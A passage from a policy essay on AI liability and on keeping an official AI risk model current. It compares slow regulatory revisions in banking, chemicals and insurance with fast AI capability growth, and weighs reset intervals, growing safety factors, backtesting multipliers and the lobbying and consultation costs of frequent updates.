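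Protecting developers from all claims once they pass the official model would give them little reason to deal with hazards outside it. Suppose a developer discovers an unlisted danger that has a 2 per cent chance of causing $500 million of harm, and could remove it for $5 million. If the developer would have to pay for the harm, its expected cost is $10 million, so the repair is worth making. If it is protected, it saves $5 million by doing nothing.

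If a pass carried no weight, however, a developer that measured everything honestly and followed every instruction could still lose a case because a jury, knowing about the accident, thought the agency's conversion should have been stricter. Companies might then put less effort into meeting the official standard and more into preparing for lawsuits.

A sensible compromise would be for courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care against the pathways listed in the official model if its measurements were accurate. The presumption would not apply to unlisted hazards or to any danger that the developer knew about and failed to report.

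Liability is not enough on its own, because no company could pay for a major epidemic, and victims may struggle to prove which AI model an attacker used. It also depends on what legislators can pass. California's law lost safety and liability provisions before it was adopted (Winshell 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). Congress took another approach with the general duty on chemical accidents, letting the government enforce it but barring private lawsuits based on it. An AI law could do the same with the residual obligation and leave victims to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability claims.

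## Keeping the official model current

An agency must revise its official model to add a newly discovered hazard, and regulators in other fields often take years to complete a revision. Frontier developers release new AI models every few months, so an official model that was accurate when it took effect could be badly wrong long before the next version.

### How long official revisions take

The Basel Committee agreed on the last part of its post-crisis bank rules in December 2017. It asked countries to apply them from January 2022, then delayed the date by a year because of the pandemic. According to Arnal and Lannoo, most of the package took effect in the EU in January 2025, but new rules for trading risk have been delayed until January 2027, and the output floor reaches its full level in 2030. The Basel Committee reports that three-quarters of member jurisdictions had published rules for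 the whole package by the end of September 2026. A year earlier, BIS had already counted the new credit-risk rules, operational-risk rules and output floor as in effect in around 80 per cent of jurisdictions.

Chemical assessments can take even longer. In 1985 EPA set up the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a central source of toxicity values for the agency. EPA began reassessing formaldehyde for IRIS in 1997, published a draft in 2010 that outside scientists criticised heavily, and finished in August 2024.

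The European Commission asked for a second generation of Eurocodes in December 2012. Countries have until March 2028 to withdraw the first generation.

| | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final Basel III rules in the EU | Agreement, December 2017 | Most rules apply, January 2025 | 7 years |
| The same package, with the full output floor | Agreement, December 2017 | Full floor, 2030 | 12 years |
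| IRIS assessment of formaldehyde | 1997 | August 2024 | 27 years |
| Second-generation Eurocodes | Request, December 2012 | Old codes withdrawn, March 2028 | 15 years |
| SWE-bench Verified, an AI coding test | Release, August 2024 | OpenAI abandons it, February 2026 | 18 months |

Calculation took up only part of this time. The Basel Committee chose the output floor's percentage in 2017, and the remaining years went on national legislation, lobbying and phasing in. Long transitions make sense for buildings that stand for 50 years and banks with 30-year mortgages, but much less for an AI product that its developer may replace before the consultation closes.

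### How fast the AI evidence changes

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the growth rate since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

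Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the speed-up may well continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

An agency that set its review interval in 2023 would have based it on much slower AI progress than has occurred since. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete about half the time, have also grown faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts their doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months, but cautions that the tasks all involve coding,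 which developers concentrate on.

An official risk model becomes inaccurate when its test stops registering progress, or when a given score no longer indicates the same amount of danger. Faster progress alone does not make the risk model obsolete, because each developer enters a new score for each new AI model.

Both have happened to tests quickly. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the grading tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so an agency could not have corrected for both with a single adjustment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that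 the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Even evaluators with unusually good access can report late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months later.

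### What goes out of date

The parts of an official model go out of date at different rates, so an agency that revised them all together would update every part only as often as the slowest-changing one needs.

| Part | Why it goes out of date | Effect on the official figure | Suitable update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Models reach full marks or learn the answers | Too low at full marks, too high if answers leak | A harder test, with older models run on both |
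| Conversion | Attackers get better tools or more practice | Usually too low | New trials, then a new expert panel |
| Baseline | Defences improve, or criminals find cheaper methods | Either | Yearly figures from police, insurers and victims |
| Harm parameter | Prices rise, or more depends on the target | Usually too low | A price index, with occasional new studies |

A saturated test is the most serious problem because it caps the estimated risk. Suppose a perfect score converts to $90 million of added damage and the trigger is $100 million. No AI model can then reach the trigger, however dangerous it is. The agency should have a replacement test ready before the leading models get close to a perfect score. It could retire a test automatically once any model scores above 80 per cent.

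An outdated baseline can instead hold back a model that has become safe enough. In the earlier invented example, defences that halved the success rates both with and without AI would cut the added damage from $140 million to $70 million, which is below the trigger. A developer would be right to complain if the agency kept using the old figures.

Harm figures usually change slowly, but inflation can lower the real value of a limit fixed in dollars. At 3 per cent inflation, a trigger of $100 million would be worth about $74 million in today's money after ten years, so the rule would gradually become stricter without anyone deciding that it should.

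### A two-year reset and a quarterly one

Suppose the true added damage from a pathway doubles every six months, while the official figure stays fixed between resets. If each reset is accurate, the official model understates the risk by a factor of

*2^(months since the reset ÷ 6)*

The factor is 2^4, or 16, just before a two-year reset and 2^0.5, or about 1.4, just before a quarterly one. The table starts with an AI model that adds $20 million of damage a year.

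| Months since the start | True added damage | Official figure, two-year resets | Official figure, quarterly resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| 12 | $80m | $20m | $80m |
| 14 | $101m | $20m | $80m |
| 15 | $113m | $20m | $113m |
| Just before 24 | $320m | $20m | $226m |

The true figure passes the $100 million trigger after about 14 months. The official model shows this at month 15 if it is reset quarterly, but not until month 24 if it is reset every two years.

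The 16-fold error is a worst case in one respect, because it assumes that none of the growth raises test scores. If test scores reflected half of the doublings, the error after two years would be fourfold. If progress sped up to a doubling every three months, however, the official figure could be too low by a factor of up to 256 with two-year resets and up to 2 with quarterly resets.

Frequent resets also achieve little if the evidence behind them is old. If the data were already nine months old when the agency published each quarterly figure, the figure would be off by a factor of four by the end of the quarter. A nine-month lag is not unusual. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came out in 2026 but tested AI models from summer 2025, and forecasters had already underestimated the speed of progress before then.

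A delay between a law's passage and its start date creates the same problem. Hashim and colleagues criticise the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act. If an agency fixed its parameters when the Act passed, a six-month doubling time would make them too low by a factor of eight on the first day they applied. The agency should use the delay to build the model and set the final figures just before they apply.

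### Reviews, expiry dates and delegated powers

The simplest remedy is a scheduled review, but it changes nothing unless somebody has to act on it. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment of its definitions. The state legislature would still have to change the law to update them.

An expiry date puts more pressure on officials to keep the model current. The Great American AI Act, a draft from the House of Representatives, would override some state AI laws for only three years. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) says this would force Congress to stay engaged with the issue. But according to Roll Call, the draft would also end the authority of CAISI, the federal AI testing body, after three years. If Congress didn't renew that authority in time, the government would lose the people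 who maintain the figures. The chemical-security programme's authority lapsed in much the same way.

Making the agency permanent and letting individual parameters expire would be safer. The law would also have to set a fallback value for expired parameters. If an expired conversion left uplift at zero, developers would gain from every missed deadline. A cautious value would give them a reason to want the review finished.

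Delegated powers let a regulator change specified figures without a new law. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to amend the Act's thresholds, and to add to its benchmarks and indicators, as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. The European Parliament and the member governments have three months to object, which they can extend to six, and they can also revoke the power. If the true risk doubled every six months, it would grow by a factor of 1.4 to 2 during the objection period alone, unless both bodies ended the period early by telling the Commission that they did not object.

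Changing a threshold's value is sometimes the wrong fix. Maldonado points out that no model on the market had used 10^26 training operations when the US government first adopted that threshold in 2023. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, and Epoch AI expects more than 200 notable models to exceed the threshold by 2030. Developers are also learning to reach the same abilities with less training compute. Raising the threshold would miss more of these efficient models, and lowering it would cover many more harmless ones. The Commission's power to add new indicators may therefore be more useful than its power to change the threshold.

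### Figures that adjust themselves

A formula can update a figure without anyone making a new decision. Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, the capital charge for shares rises by up to ten percentage points when prices are well above their three-year average, and falls by up to ten when they are well below it. An AI agency could similarly tie repair costs to a price index and the baseline for invoice fraud to reported losses.

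The conversion is harder to automate because nobody publishes a regular series of figures on how much AI helps criminals. Tying it to a general index of AI capability would make the official model count the same progress twice wherever the developer's test score already reflects it.

The agency could instead apply an interim safety factor that grows with the age of the conversion. If its best estimate is that uplift doubles every six months, the factor would be 1.4 after three months, 4 after a year and 16 after two years. Developers could calculate the factor for their planned release date in advance.

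This covers only the expected growth, but uncertainty about the growth rate also builds up. The conversion error from the section on building codes has a standard deviation of 1.15 in natural logs, so covering the 95th percentile requires a margin of 6.6. If the agency thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the doubling time is between 4.4 and 9.4 months, the combined factor for growth and uncertainty rises from 6.6 on the first day to 9.5 after three months, 31 after a year and about 200 after two years. An agency couldn't reasonably stop a product because of a 200-fold allowance for what it doesn't know. A growing factor can cover a gap of a few months, but the agency still needs to do the reset.

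A growing factor would, however, give developers a reason to support the agency's budget and share their data, whereas they benefit from its delays when the conversion is frozen. It would also unfairly penalize them for the agency's slowness, even if their own products had not changed. The law could cap the factor at, say, 4, and require the agency to reset the conversion or decide cases individually once the factor reached the cap.

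### Storm factors and trading losses

European insurance offers a precedent for changing the numbers in an official model without changing its structure. Insurers using the Solvency II standard formula report the value of the property they insure in each zone. The rules set factors for storms, floods, hail, earthquakes and subsidence, which convert those values into a loss so large that only one year in 200 would be worse. If an insurer covers property worth €10 billion and the storm factor is 0.10 per cent, its official storm loss is €10 million. If regulators raise the factor to 0.14 per cent, the loss becomes €14 million, and the insurer needs no new data.

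The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) began reassessing these factors in 2023, held a consultation in 2024 and sent its recommendations to the European Commission in January 2025. It focused on the countries and perils for which the evidence had changed. The new factors are due to take effect in January 2027, along with a wider reform of Solvency II that requires a review of the factors at least every five years. Four years is quick compared with Basel III or formaldehyde and probably fast enough for storms, but it would be far too slow for a conversion that might double twice a year.

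Banking supervisors have a faster method, which responds to a model's mistakes before anyone has explained them. Under the Basel Committee's 1996 rules, a bank that uses its own trading model estimates each day a loss that it should exceed on only 1 per cent of days. Over 250 trading days, its losses should therefore exceed the estimate two or three times. The supervisor counts how many times they did and, if there are too many, raises the multiplier used to calculate the bank's capital requirement.

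| Failures in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 3.40 |
| 6 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 |

If the failures are independent, an accurate model has about an 11 per cent chance of five or more, so the multiplier sometimes penalises a bank for bad luck. It also leaves many poor models unpenalised, since one that fails twice as often as it should still has a 44 per cent chance of staying in the top row. The Basel Committee's newer trading rules use the same approach but lower the starting multiplier to 1.5.

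An AI agency could test its own figures this way. Each quarter it might publish upper limits for 20 quantities it will soon be able to check, such as reported losses from invoice fraud or success rates in new uplift trials. If it expects each limit to hold 95 per cent of the time, about one should fail. Four or more would fail by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, provided the outcomes are independent. That many failures could automatically raise a safety factor until the agency had found the cause.

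The device would work less well for AI, for two reasons. A bank has a reason to improve its model because it pays for the model's failures, but the agency would lack that incentive because developers would pay for the failures of its model. The count also would not show whether the model is right about engineered epidemics or other catastrophes too rare to check.

Governments may also suspend an automatic rule when it starts to hurt. In early 2020, markets moved so violently that banks' trading models failed repeatedly. European and British authorities let banks leave many of those failures out of the count. They could reasonably argue that a pandemic did not show the models were badly built, and that higher requirements could have made the crisis worse. But an AI agency would hear similar arguments whenever a sudden jump in capability pushed several developers over the trigger at once.

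### What faster revision costs

Every revision is another opportunity for lobbying. An official source of figures can also lose its position while its numbers stay available, as IRIS shows. In an April 27 memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026), the EPA's deputy administrator moved the work of setting toxicity values from the central IRIS programme to the EPA offices that write regulations. Existing IRIS values remain public, with a disclaimer that they are not necessarily meant as regulatory limits. Fotouhi also told the offices to review their past use of the values and encouraged outsiders to do the same.

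Some of the memo's reasons are serious. According to the memo, combining cautious assumptions can produce "safe" levels far below natural levels, and regulatory offices lost time reconciling IRIS values with their own laws. For ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, EPA now thinks two modelling choices made the IRIS value up to five times too strict.

More than 80 industry groups had also lobbied to close the research office that housed IRIS, according to EHN's *Trump administration's elimination of EPA’s research office weakens chemical risk oversight*. The National Association of Manufacturers had complained that the programme did not follow regular rulemaking requirements. EPA had previously prided itself on the programme's impartiality, ProPublica reported.

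Congress had never authorised IRIS in statute, so a memo was enough to move its work. An AI agency would be safer with its duties written into law. Moving the work also makes figures harder to compare. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a shift towards separate toxicity values for each programme, and two offices could now choose different uncertainty factors for the same chemical. An official AI model would lose much of its purpose if the energy, health and defence departments each set their own conversions.

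Consultation catches errors but takes time, as the dispute over the Federal Reserve's stress tests showed. The agency could match the amount of consultation to the type of change. It could update a number with 30 days' notice if it used a published method and the new value fell within a published range. New pathways, new formulas and changes outside the range would need full consultation. Emergency measures against new hazards would have a separate, faster process.

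This division would also help developers plan, because they can adapt to a new number in a familiar formula much more easily than to a new formula. Arnal and Lannoo argue that a rule that keeps changing is expensive even when it is lenient, because firms must keep rebuilding their systems and regulators must keep recalibrating.

Developers would still want to know which figures will apply on release day. The agency could let them lock in the current parameters for 90 days before a release. With quarterly resets and a six-month doubling time, the parameters could already be three months old when locked, so the worst error would rise from 1.4-fold to twofold. That larger error seems tolerable if it lets developers plan a launch, at least for pathways where the developer can withdraw the model later. For open weights, the agency should use the newest figures.

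The law also has to say whether a reset applies to AI models already on sale. If those models are exempt, criminals can keep using an old model even though a new one with the same score would not be allowed. If the reset does apply, a developer that passed last year may suddenly have to add safeguards. Giving the developer a fixed period to comply would be fairer than exempting the old model permanently.

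Finally, frequent resets make it hard to tell whether AI is becoming more dangerous or the agency has changed its assumptions. Suppose last year's AI model had an official figure of $80 million and this year's has $150 million. If the agency recalculates last year's figure with the new parameters and gets $130 million, $50 million of the rise comes from the recalibration and $20 million from the new AI model. Publishing both figures would take little extra work, provided the agency numbers each version of its official model and developers keep their old test logs.
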